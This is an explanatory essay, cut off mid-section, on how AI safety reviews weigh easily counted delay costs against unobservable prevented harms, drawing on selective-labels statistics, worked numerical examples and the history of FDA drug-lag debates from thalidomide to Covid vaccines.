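# Visible delay costs and unseen prevented harms in AI safety review

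## What does a safety review weigh, and why is one side hard to see?

A safety review is the testing and judgement used to decide whether a developer releases an AI system as it is, changes it first, or holds it back. Reviewers typically test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for unwanted behaviour, such as acting outside its instructions. They then compare the results with rules the company wrote in advance. OpenAI (2026), for example, uses its Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks from its models. Most such policies include conditions for halting deployment. The evaluation group METR found them in nine of the twelve published company policies it compared in 2025, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

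Companies have delayed models over safety concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Two months later, Anthropic put off training its newest model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive said that no specific incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). An analyst can estimate the cost of such a delay by multiplying its length by a revenue figure. The harm it prevents can't be measured this way, because if the extra work succeeds, the harm does not happen and there is nothing to count.

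A safety review weighs delay cost against averted harm. Delay cost is everything that anyone loses because a system comes out later than it could have, including the company's revenue, its lead over rivals, and the benefit to a hospital or a student who would have used the system sooner. Averted harm is harm that would have occurred if the company had released the system as it stood, but did not occur because of the review. Both are counterfactual, because they depend on what would have happened if the company had decided differently. But a company can estimate lost sales from price lists and earlier launches, and it usually has much less evidence for estimating the harm from a disaster that didn't happen.

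### Four outcomes

Suppose, for simplicity, that each system either would or would not cause serious harm if released, and that the company either releases it or holds it. This gives four possible outcomes.

| | The company releases it | The company holds it |
|---|---|---|
| It would do serious harm | Wrongful release | Correct hold |
| It would do no serious harm | Correct release | Needless hold |

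*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applies the same grid to judges who must either release an arrested person on a signature or demand cash bail. In their terms, a false negative is releasing someone who then commits a crime, and a false positive is demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well. These errors correspond to a wrongful release and a needless hold in a safety review.

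Each system has two potential outcomes: the harm that follows if the company releases it and the harm that follows if the company holds it. Averted harm is the first minus the second. Because the company either releases the system or holds it, we can observe only one of these harms and can't calculate the difference directly.

When a system is held, we can't observe the harm its release would have caused. The harm if held is often about zero, but thieves might steal the model, or a rival might release an equally dangerous one a month later, and then much of the harm happens anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe an earlier classification of bail cases that makes the same distinction. A case is "preventable" if the person would offend only when released, "risky" if they would offend whatever the judge decides, and "safe" if they would not offend either way, so a hold averts harm only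 in the preventable cases.

### Selective observation

The outcome of releasing a system is visible only if a company releases it. The main consequence of this selective observation is that correct holds and needless holds look alike, because in both cases the system stays unreleased and nothing bad happens.

The machine-learning literature calls this the selective labels problem, a name from *The Selective Labels Problem* by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017). Their example is also bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Medicine has an older version, known as verification bias. Doctors tend to order the definitive test only for patients who already look ill, which distorts estimates of how accurate the first test was. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this problem to work by Begg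 and Greenes in 1983.

More data does not solve the problem. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, had records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, but could not observe what the people whom judges jailed would have done if released. They could easily estimate the effect of jailing someone whom a judge had released, because that person's later conduct was on file, but estimating the effect of releasing someone whom a judge had jailed was hard. They partly addressed this by using the fact that cases are assigned to judges almost at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, and the conduct of people whom only the lenient judges release gives some evidence of what the strict judges prevented. An AI company, by contrast, reviews only a handful of major models a year and does not randomly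 assign them to strict or lenient reviewers.

Even a randomised trial can fail to show how often caution was needless. In the trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, chance decided whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw an algorithm's risk assessment. This let them measure how often judges wrongly released people, with and without the algorithm, and whether the algorithm changed the rate of needless cash bail. They could not measure that rate itself, and they show that nobody could from such data without further assumptions. In AI, the equivalent is the number of needless holds, the figure a critic of safety review would most like to know. It could not be measured without such assumptions even under conditions far better than any AI company has.

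### When a hold is worth its cost

None of this stops a reviewer from reasoning sensibly before the decision. Let p be the chance that a system does serious harm on release, H the size of that harm, and D the delay cost. Releasing the system costs pH on average. Holding it costs D. So the basic rule is to hold when

pH > D.

The break-even probability, D/H, is the smallest chance of averting the harm at which the delay is worth its cost. With a delay cost (D) of $50 million and a possible harm (H) of $1 billion, it is 5%.

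A billion dollars is a convenient figure for H because lawmakers already use it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage, or to death or serious injury for more than 50 people. Anterola and colleagues, who report those definitions, also show how to estimate the expected harm from misuse. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm per success, then subtract the harm that attackers would have done without AI. They say their cyber figures are illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number.

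The rule also assumes that a hold removes all of the harm. If a hold removes only part of it, H should count only that part, and the case for waiting weakens. A reviewer worried about irreversible disasters may reject a second assumption, that a 1% chance of losing $1 billion is as bad as a certain loss of $10 million. Finally, the rule counts D as a loss for every hold, including the correct ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues mostly use a version in which correct decisions carry no loss, which would move the break-even point from D/H to D/(D + H), or from 5% to about 4.8% here. The gap is small whenever H is much larger than D.

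It is harder to decide whose delay cost to count. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the release of AI systems that anyone can download, includes a yearly delay cost and the harm from release in one calculation of social welfare. A company making its own decision may well use a narrower delay cost. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model a lab that gives security teams early access to a new AI model and must choose how long to wait before releasing it to the public. They warn that a lab may choose too short a wait if it weighs only its private delay cost. They also found no public data to support the delay costs in their model, so even the supposedly countable side is partly hidden from outsiders.

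### A hundred hypothetical systems

In a hypothetical review of 100 systems, 5 would each cause $1 billion of harm if released. The review holds 14 of the 100, at a delay cost of $50 million each. Four of the 14 are harmful, so one harmful system is released.

| Outcome | Systems | What actually follows | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful release | 1 | $1 billion of harm | $1 billion of harm |
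| Correct release | 85 | No serious harm | Nothing unusual |
| Correct hold | 4 | $4 billion averted, $200 million of delay | Part of a $700 million delay bill |
| Needless hold | 10 | $500 million of delay | Part of the same $700 million |

Without a review, the 100 systems would have caused $5 billion of harm. With it, the total loss is $1.7 billion, of which $1 billion comes from the failure and $700 million from the delays. The review therefore saves a net $3.3 billion. But the record doesn't show the $4 billion of harm it prevented, and nobody can tell the 4 correct holds from the 10 needless ones. An executive who relied on the record alone would see only that the department cost $700 million and missed the one system that failed.

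An analyst who estimates the averted harm by applying the failure rate among released systems to the held ones will get too low a figure, because reviewers deliberately hold the systems that look worst. One of the 86 released systems failed, or about 1.2%. At that rate, the 14 held systems would include 0.16 harmful ones, and the review would have averted about $163 million in harm, much less than it cost. The actual figure is about 25 times higher. The error grows as the review improves. If the reviewers had caught all five harmful systems, no released system would have failed, and this method would have put the averted harm at zero.

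Based on the record alone, anywhere from 0 to 14 of the held systems could have been harmful, so the averted harm could be anywhere from $0 to $14 billion. Averting the harm from just one such system would cover the full cost of the delays.

Ten of the 14 holds, or 71%, were needless. A critic who picked a held system at random and called the hold a mistake would usually be right, but would be wrong to conclude that the review as a whole was a mistake. Had the company chosen the 14 systems by lot, it would on average have caught 0.7 harmful ones and averted $700 million in harm, exactly the cost of the delays. The entire $3.3 billion net benefit therefore comes from the reviewers' ability to tell dangerous systems from safe ones, and the record contains almost no evidence of that ability.

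In practice, a company rarely shelves a model for good. It usually changes the model and releases it later. If the changed version launches without incident, that is little evidence of what the original would have done.

### The seen, the unseen and the legible

The French economist Frédéric Bastiat described the general pattern in his 1850 essay *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen*. A boy breaks a window, and onlookers console his father by saying that glaziers need work too. They can see the six francs the glazier earns, but nobody sees the shoes the father would otherwise have bought or the shoemaker who loses the sale. Bastiat wanted economists to count both the glazier's gain and the shoemaker's loss.

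People on either side of an argument about delay can use Bastiat's distinction between the seen and the unseen. Averted harm is unseen in his sense. But the shoemaker in his broken-window parable goes without a benefit, and the closest match in AI is the person whom an earlier release would have helped.

Which effects people see also depends on what their institution counts. The political scientist James C. Scott called a thing "legible" if, roughly, a decision-maker can easily see, count and compare it. His main example, in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), is forestry in 18th-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials there reduced a forest to the revenue its timber could yield each year, and left out the fodder, kindling and medicines that local people took from it. Foresters then replanted in straight rows of a single species to suit this measure. Yields were good for nearly a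 century, until the soil was depleted. Scott thought companies were at least as prone to this as states, because for them "simplification must pay". By the same logic, a company that judges its reviewers by days of delay gives them a reason to hold back fewer systems, regardless of how that affects harm.

An AI company can easily see the weeks and revenue it loses to delay, but in lending the harm from holding back is harder to see. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a small-loans company that had repayment data only for the loans it had approved. A default showed up in the lender's own accounts, but the lender had no record of the harm to applicants who were refused and would have repaid, and those applicants bore most of it. Critics of drug regulation have long made a similar complaint about patients who die waiting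 for a treatment, and institutions may well lean towards whichever error they see less of. The harm from delay may be visible only where the people who decide are also the ones who lose by waiting.

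## What did the drug-lag debate show about unseen costs?

A drug regulator is in the opposite position from an AI company, because the harm it averts is well known and the harm from its delays is hard to see. It loses no sales when it holds a medicine back, and many of the patients who die waiting for that medicine never learn that it exists. Since the early 1970s, critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have argued that its delays do more harm than its caution prevents. They call the problem drug lag, which can mean the time between a drug's availability in one country and its approval in another or, more loosely, any delay that regulation causes.

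### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

The famous case is thalidomide, which a German company introduced in 1957 as an unusually safe sedative and which eventually went on sale in more than 40 countries. In 1960 the application to sell it in the United States went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, who withheld approval because she thought the testing was inadequate. She was still looking into reports of nerve damage when news came from abroad in 1961 that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thousands of babies in other countries were born with them. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for keeping the drug off the US market.

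Her decision is a rare example of a hold that visibly prevented harm. Other countries had released the drug, so Americans could see from their experience what would have happened at home. Kelsey had not predicted this harm, since she was investigating nerve damage. If asked in 1960 to estimate how much harm the delay would prevent, she would probably have guessed far too low.

Thalidomide still did some harm in the United States, where a company could then hand out an unapproved drug for research with almost no supervision. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets this way. About 20,000 patients took the drug, including 624 women whose doctors reported them as pregnant. American mothers who got it from these domestic sources had ten babies with deformities.

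Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Under the 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence only that a new drug was safe, and it could sell the drug unless the FDA rejected it within sixty days. The amendments ended this automatic approval. They also required companies to get FDA clearance before testing a drug on people, and to show through well-controlled studies that the drug worked.

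Critics find this ironic, because thalidomide was unsafe rather than ineffective, and Kelsey had stopped it under the old law. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, in an article quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, call the amendments a second thalidomide tragedy, worse than the first. Their criticism of the requirement to prove effectiveness is fair, but it is weaker against the new controls on testing, because loosely supervised testing harmed the ten American babies.

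Approval became slower and more expensive. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962, and about 72,000 pages for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. The FDA's average time to approve a new drug rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to admittedly crude data in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978).

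### Wardell's comparison with Britain

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, looked for the harm from this delay by comparing the United States with Britain, which introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Among the drugs that came out in either country from 1962 to 1971, he found 98 that were available in only one of them, and 77 of those were in Britain.

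Having more drugs is not necessarily better, so Wardell also reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and surveyed doctors in both countries. British doctors considered the drugs important, but American doctors had mostly not heard of them, as one would expect if the harm from delay is hard to see. Wardell concluded that Britain had suffered little from the extra side effects and that the United States had lost more than it gained.

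Nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping pill, reached the United States five years after Britain. According to Henninger's *Drug Lag*, Wardell estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from more dangerous sedatives during the delay.

The FDA at first denied that the drug lag caused any losses. At Senate hearings in 1973, the director of its Bureau of Drugs said he knew of no significant foreign drug "known to be safe and effective" that Americans lacked and had no good alternative to. Seidman points out that this is close to a tautology. The FDA would normally have approved any drug it considered known to be safe and effective, so by this test no delay could count as harmful.

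A year later, the bureau's next director withdrew the claim and agreed that some of the missing drugs would be improvements. By then the agency had found an internal bottleneck. Staff told Seidman that one official, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs, had been able to block heart drugs. The FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972.

The gap between the two countries continued from 1977 to 1987. In that period, American patients gained access to 204 new drugs, 114 of which were already on sale in Britain, on average for more than five years. Britain gained 186, only 41 of which were already on sale in the United States. The researchers also compared how often each country took drugs off the market for safety reasons. They found little difference and concluded that the delay had not protected Americans from serious unforeseen side effects.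 This is better evidence than a list of missing drugs because the researchers looked for the benefit of waiting as well as the harm. But regulators withdraw a drug only after someone notices the harm, so comparing withdrawals can miss harms that are hard to notice.

Wardell wanted to keep the review, but he proposed that the FDA release new drugs earlier to doctors and hospitals equipped to monitor them, and track the results more closely. This would have reduced the harm from delay while producing evidence about any harm the drugs caused.

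### Peltzman's estimate

In 1973, Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tried to estimate the total costs and benefits of the 1962 amendments. He first had to estimate how many new drugs companies would have launched without them. Between 1948 and 1962, the number of new drugs had risen and fallen with demand for medicine, after a lag. Peltzman used that relationship to predict launches after 1962, and attributed the whole gap between his prediction and the actual number to the law. Henninger reports that launches fell from 43 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments to 16 a year in the decade after.

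He then asked whether the missing drugs would have been any good. If companies had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs before 1962, he reasoned, demand for a new drug should have dropped over its first few years as doctors learned the truth. He found little difference between demand shortly after launch and demand four years later. So the law had not saved patients much money on drugs that didn't work.

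Peltzman measured gains and losses as consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay. He put the benefit of avoiding ineffective drugs at roughly $100 million a year. He put the loss of new drugs and of information about them at $300 million to $400 million a year, and the loss from reduced competition for existing drugs at another $50 million. The net loss was therefore about $250 million to $350 million a year, and Peltzman thought Congress should repeal the amendments.

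He was much more tentative about safety. He thought the law had so far neither prevented much harm nor blocked any extraordinary advance. He still suggested that Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide to get major new treatments sooner.

The main objection is to how he used the gap. A model that includes only demand can't show why supply changed, and several other things changed around 1962. Researchers may have already made the easier discoveries. Toxicology had improved, so companies might have run longer and more expensive tests anyway. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told the Senate that launches would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing" for a couple of years.

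Grabowski and colleagues tested these explanations by using Britain as a control. A shortage of easy discoveries, better toxicology and the fear of another thalidomide should have affected both countries. They counted the new chemical entities (drugs based on compounds never sold before) that each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of research, at 1963 prices.

| Period | United States | Britain |
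|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs produced per research dollar fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and to about a third in Britain. The British decline suggests that causes other than American law contributed. If it captures all of those causes, American regulation roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. More careful calculations gave a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, or more than a third of the total increase in cost. After Britain tightened its own rules in 1971, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell faster there than in the United States.

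Peltzman was wrong to blame the law for everything, but it probably had a large effect. Grabowski and colleagues think their method underestimates that effect, since British rules also tightened somewhat in the 1960s and British companies wanted to sell in the United States too. But they had only two years of British data from before 1962, so unusually good results in 1960 and 1961 could distort the comparison.

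Another dispute was about which kinds of new drugs had declined. The FDA argued that only minor ones had, and that the number of important ones had held steady. Sales are evidence against this. New chemical entities launched from 1957 to 1961 accounted for 20% of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, but those launched from 1967 to 1971 accounted for only 5.5%. But sales are an imperfect guide to medical value. As one senator pointed out to Peltzman, doctors were frequently prescribing a drug that most experts thought they should hardly use at all. If doctors don't learn from experience which drugs work, stable demand for a drug is poor evidence that it works.

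The senator was Gaylord Nelson, and his main argument shows how hard it is to argue for an unseen cost. He repeatedly asked Peltzman to "name one, just one significant drug entity" that Americans were missing. Peltzman replied that he wasn't a pharmacologist, and that much of the loss came from drugs that companies had never developed. Nobody could have named drugs that didn't exist. Nelson told him that he therefore had no case.

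### The invisible graveyard

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, thought that Congress was pushing his staff towards delay. He told senators in 1974 that the agency could find no hearing in its history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count. Officials could therefore expect Congress to investigate when they approved a controversial drug, but not when they rejected one.

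Critics argue that the FDA has an incentive to delay because the victims of a bad approval can be identified and the victims of delay can't. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* illustrates this with an imaginary boy called Tommy. If a new drug makes Tommy ill, reporters film him in hospital and interview his parents, and the FDA gets some of the blame. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctors probably never hear of the drug. A bad approval also tends to be corrected, because the injuries lead to complaints and reviews, but a mistaken delay can go on for years without prompting either.

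The economist Alex Tabarrok and other critics say these unseen victims lie in an "invisible graveyard." Sam Kazman made much the same argument in 1990, in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*. He wrote that whenever the FDA announces that a new drug will start saving lives, someone should ask how many people died waiting for it.

Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing the first genetically engineered human insulin, recalls that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". The FDA approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after receiving the application, so the delay was short. But the supervisor based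 his refusal on the risk of blame, without considering patients.

The AIDS epidemic comes closer to testing the argument. People with AIDS knew which experimental drugs existed, knew they were dying, and were well organised. In October 1988 a large group of them protested at the FDA's headquarters, chanting "No more deaths!" The agency had already reviewed AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 107 days, and it later loosened its rules on access to unapproved drugs. The FDA moved faster when the victims of delay became visible, as the argument predicts.

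The argument is weaker as an account of all the pressure on the agency, because an agency that generally leans towards delay can still rush particular drugs. Drug companies can count the days they lose to a review, and they have lawyers and lobbyists. In 1974, eleven FDA scientists told Congress that their superiors always backed them when they recommended approval and often harassed them when they raised doubts. According to Seidman, the long inquiry that followed found that senior officials had improperly sidelined reviewers they considered too hostile to the industry, although the officials had acted on their own views and not under industry control.

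Seidman also notes that a preference for identifiable victims can lead to too little protection. People will spend almost any amount to rescue a trapped miner, but much less per life on making mines safer. Whether this preference leads to more or less protection depends on which victims are identifiable. At the FDA, they were the people whom an approved drug had injured.

### Counting deaths from delay

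Kazman proposed a simple way to calculate how many people die because of a delay, which can't be inferred from the agency's reason to delay. His "post-approval audit" multiplies the number of lives a drug could save each year by the length of the FDA's review.

Kazman's first example is misoprostol, which prevents stomach ulcers caused by aspirin and similar painkillers. These ulcers were killing 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year, and the drug reportedly reduced the ulcers by 94%. The FDA took nine and a half months to approve it. Kazman concluded that 8,000 to 15,000 people had died because of the review (multiplying the figures gives about 7,400 for the lower estimate).

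This estimate is right only if everyone at risk takes the drug and preventing 94% of ulcers prevents 94% of deaths. Kazman admits that the drug might never reach everyone, but replies that it would have reached its eventual level of use nine and a half months sooner without the review. This is a good answer to the objection that doctors adopt new drugs slowly, but it means the audit should use the number of lives the drug actually saves each year. If a tenth of the patients at risk ended up taking it, the delay would have caused about 740 to 1,490 deaths.

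His calculation for streptokinase, which dissolves the blood clots that cause heart attacks, has the same problem. American hospitals admitted about 700,000 heart-attack patients each year, and 9% of them died there. The drug cut such deaths by 18%, so it would save about 11,000 lives a year, or 22,000 over a two-year review, if every patient received it.

The audit also includes only drugs that the FDA went on to approve, so in hindsight every delay looks needless. It leaves out drugs that the FDA rejected or that companies abandoned because they expected a rejection, although review does most of its good by stopping such drugs. An audit of this kind can therefore only find that review increased deaths.

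The best-known claim about deaths from drug lag concerns beta-blockers, which slow the heart and reduce the risk of death after a heart attack. Critics say Europeans had them from 1967 but Americans had to wait until 1976, because the FDA wanted long-term animal studies to check whether the drugs caused tumours. In 1978 Wardell wrote that one beta-blocker, practolol, could be saving 10,000 American lives a year. Multiplying that figure by a delay of about ten years gives 100,000 deaths.

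That multiplication assumes that doctors in 1967 would have known to prescribe the drugs to heart-attack survivors. Practolol went on sale in Britain only in 1970, and the large trial that found it reduced cardiac deaths among these patients did not report until 1975. Before then, few doctors would have had reason to prescribe it for that purpose. A count that starts when the evidence appeared would exclude the eight years from 1967 to 1975.

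Americans also had another beta-blocker, propranolol, which was already on sale in the United States by the time of the 1973 hearings. Practolol had fewer side effects on the heart and lungs, so it suited some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not take propranolol. For everyone else, the delay meant losing only practolol's advantage over propranolol, which was much smaller than its advantage over no treatment.

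In Britain, practolol damaged some patients' eyes, blinding a few, and caused scarring inside the abdomen. Its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s, around the time the trial showed its benefits. Doctors therefore had hardly any time when they both knew that practolol saved lives and thought it safe enough to prescribe widely.

Wardell knew this when he made his estimate. He argued that the harm from side effects "can now be made trivial by comparison", and saving 10,000 lives a year would indeed outweigh a great many injuries. But doctors knew what to look for only because British patients had already been hurt. Later trials showed that other beta-blockers also save lives after a heart attack, so Wardell was right about the class of drugs. The FDA's caution may well have led to thousands of deaths, but the evidence doesn't support a figure of 100,000.

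Sinn's recent paper *The Continuous Evidence Generation Protocol* goes much further, estimating that delays in drug testing since 1962 have caused 102 million deaths, with a 95% interval of 37 million to 214 million. The calculation assumes that without trials to test whether a drug works, patients would get each successful drug 8.2 years earlier, which is the average time those trials take.

But trials are how doctors find out which drugs are successful. Grabowski and colleagues reported in 1978 that fewer than one in ten compounds that entered human testing ever became a product. Without the trials, patients would have had access to the failures as well, with no reliable way to tell them apart, and some would have taken a useless drug instead of one that worked. The estimate includes all the benefits of getting the successful drugs early, even though only the trials showed which drugs those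 were. A faster FDA also could not have helped the many people around the world who die because they can't afford a drug that is already on sale.

Much of the total comes from the choice of counterfactual. Spread evenly, 102 million deaths over 8.2 years is about 12 million for each year of delay. By the same method, a reform that shortened the process by six months would save about 6 million lives, even before correcting the method's other assumptions. The interval of 37 million to 214 million covers uncertainty about the inputs, such as the length of the delay, but not the possibility that the imagined world without trials could never have existed.

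### Studies that count both sides

A law Congress passed in 1992 gave researchers a chance to see what faster drug reviews do. It let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. By 1997 the deadline was ten months for a standard drug and six months for a priority one. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

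Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, estimated that patients and companies gained $18 billion to $31 billion from the faster reviews and lost at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion from reduced safety. The published version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), expressed the result in years of life. Earlier access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years, and unsafe drugs caused the loss of no more than about 56,000.

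They intended the second figure as an extreme upper limit. They took the drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons, and attributed all the harm from those drugs to faster review. This favors critics of faster review, since a slower review might have approved the same drugs. But the researchers counted the harm using reports that doctors, patients and companies send to the FDA when they suspect a side effect, and most side effects go unreported.

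For example, Philipson and colleagues used such reports to attribute about 1,300 deaths to Vioxx, a painkiller that its manufacturer withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, had instead compared patients taking Vioxx with similar patients taking other painkillers. In 2005, he and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States, and that about 44% of such attacks are fatal. Even the lower figure implies nearly 39,000 deaths. If each victim lost ten years of life, the total for Vioxx alone would be about 390,000 lost years of life, more than the entire estimated gain from faster reviews.

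Nobody knows whether a longer review would have kept Vioxx off the market, so the case doesn't show that the deadlines did more harm than good. It does undermine the idea that the victims of a bad approval are always easy to see. Thalidomide caused a rare and unmistakable injury, but heart attacks are common, and a doctor whose patient had one while taking Vioxx had no particular reason to suspect the drug. An FDA official dismissed Graham's figures as the product of a mathematical model rather than real deaths, which is what defenders of the agency had long said about the victims of drug lag.

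Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter worked with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn to find out whether drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. They collected approval times for every new type of drug that the agency had reviewed between 1950 and 2004, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

Drugs approved close to a deadline had serious problems more often than other drugs, although the size of the difference is in dispute. The original paper reported such problems with 14% of the drugs approved close to a deadline and 3% of the others, counting drugs that left the market or had to carry a "black box", the FDA's strongest warning. The FDA found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said that many were also missing from the agency's records. KFF Health News' *Revised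 Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

The correction reduced the ratio from nearly five to three. The corrected figures also depend on few cases, about 13 of 88 drugs (15%) and about 11 of 226 (5%). Reviewers might also leave the most difficult drugs until last, and those drugs would have had more problems even without a deadline. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that faster review is harmless. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* had praised the deadlines for reducing delay without increasing the rate of safety withdrawals. Withdrawals are too rare to reveal much, and Carpenter and his colleagues found the difference by also counting warnings and looking at when each drug was approved.

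The two sets of findings are compatible. Faster reviews may have done more good than harm overall, while the rush before each deadline let through some drugs that needed another few weeks of review. In that case, the FDA should hire more reviewers or allow short extensions rather than return to 33-month reviews.

How cautious to be also depends on the disease. By convention, a drug trial should have no more than a 2.5% chance of making a useless drug look effective. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated the percentage that would minimise the total expected harm to patients, counting both the side effects of useless drugs and the deaths of people who go without good ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, it was roughly 25%. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was between 1% and 2%. By this measure,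 the FDA was too strict about pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient about prostate cancer. The exact figures depend on how bad one thinks a side effect is compared with the disease, but a single standard is unlikely to be right for every drug.

### When the delay became visible

During the Covid-19 pandemic, much of the public began to see delay costs. In December 2020, while the FDA was considering the first vaccine, Tabarrok posted on Twitter that 14,696 Americans had died of the disease since Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation. He recalled in Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* (2021) that people accused him of exaggerating. Within weeks, the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein was criticising the FDA for being slow to approve home tests, and Vivek Murthy, the nominee for surgeon general, agreed that the agency had been too conservative.

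The victims of delay are normally hidden because people would have to imagine an unknown drug for an unknown patient. This time, the public knew that the vaccine existed and when Pfizer had applied, and newspapers printed the number of deaths every day.

Even so, Tabarrok's figure is the number of people who died during the wait, not the number who died because of it. The vaccine takes a couple of weeks to start working, so immediate authorisation would have come too late for most of them. The deaths that the three-week review caused came later, among people who could have had one of the few million doses then ready. That number could still be large, but estimating it requires a model of who would have received those doses and how many of them would have caught the virus.

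The FDA was also moving much faster than usual. *Peltzman Revisited*, which applies Peltzman's approach to more recent decisions, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. An agency can save many lives by hurrying and still lose some by not hurrying more, so both of the claims Americans argued over that winter were plausible.

In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher scheme under which it aims to review selected drugs in one to two months, instead of the usual ten to twelve. Given what Carpenter and his colleagues found about approvals close to a deadline, the FDA should separately track the safety of these drugs after approval.

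## How is the cost of delaying an AI system worked out, and what does the figure leave out?

An AI company that delays a model can estimate the cost more easily than the FDA's critics could, because it has sales records and a launch plan. But multiplying the length of the delay by weekly revenue leaves out the company's lead over rivals, the benefits users go without, and what developers can learn only from real use. The company's accounts help in estimating some of these losses, but each estimate also depends on what would have happened if the system had come out sooner.

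| Part of the delay cost | What the company has on record | What it has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales of its current models, cost of the extra testing | Sales of the new model, and whether buyers waited for it |
| Lead over rivals | The date it finished its own model | When rivals would have caught up |
| Benefits to users | Prices and usage of its current models | What the new model was worth to users beyond its price |
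| Learning from use | Faults that users found in earlier models | Faults that an earlier release would have revealed |

### Postponed sales and lost sales

A hypothetical company expects a new model to bring in an extra $40 million a week for 26 weeks, until a successor replaces it. That comes to $1.04 billion. A safety review then delays the launch by three weeks.

If every customer waits and the successor also slips by three weeks, the company makes the same sales three weeks later. It loses only what it could have earned on the money in the meantime, about $6 million at 10% a year. If the successor still arrives on its original date, the company sells the model for 23 weeks instead of 26 and loses $120 million. If a rival also launches during the delay and takes a quarter of the new sales for those 23 weeks, the company loses another $230 million.

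| What happens to the sales | Delay cost to the company | Break-even probability for a $1 billion harm |
|---|---|---|
| The company makes them all three weeks later | $6 million | 0.6% |
| It loses three weeks of sales | $120 million | 12% |
| It loses three weeks of sales and a quarter of the rest | $350 million | 35% |

A reviewer who sees a 5% chance of a $1 billion harm should therefore hold the model in the first case and release it in the other two, even though the length of the delay and the weekly revenue are the same in all three.

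These figures are also sales rather than profits. If the company spends 60 cents of every dollar of sales on running the model, losing $120 million in sales costs it $48 million in profit. The break-even probability falls from 12% to 4.8%, so the same reviewer should now narrowly favour the hold.

The company can't check afterwards which case it was in. It knows how many people bought the model after the launch, but not how many would have bought it three weeks earlier or whether the rival would have won the same customers anyway.

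The cost to the public may be quite different. When customers go to a rival, the rival gains the sales and they get a similar model, so most of the extra $230 million moves from one company to another. When customers wait, the company loses little, but they go without the better model for three weeks, and a student with an exam in the second week gets no help from it. As with the beta-blocker practolol, users lose the new product's advantage over whatever they already have, which may be large for a few and negligible for most.

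### The lead over rivals

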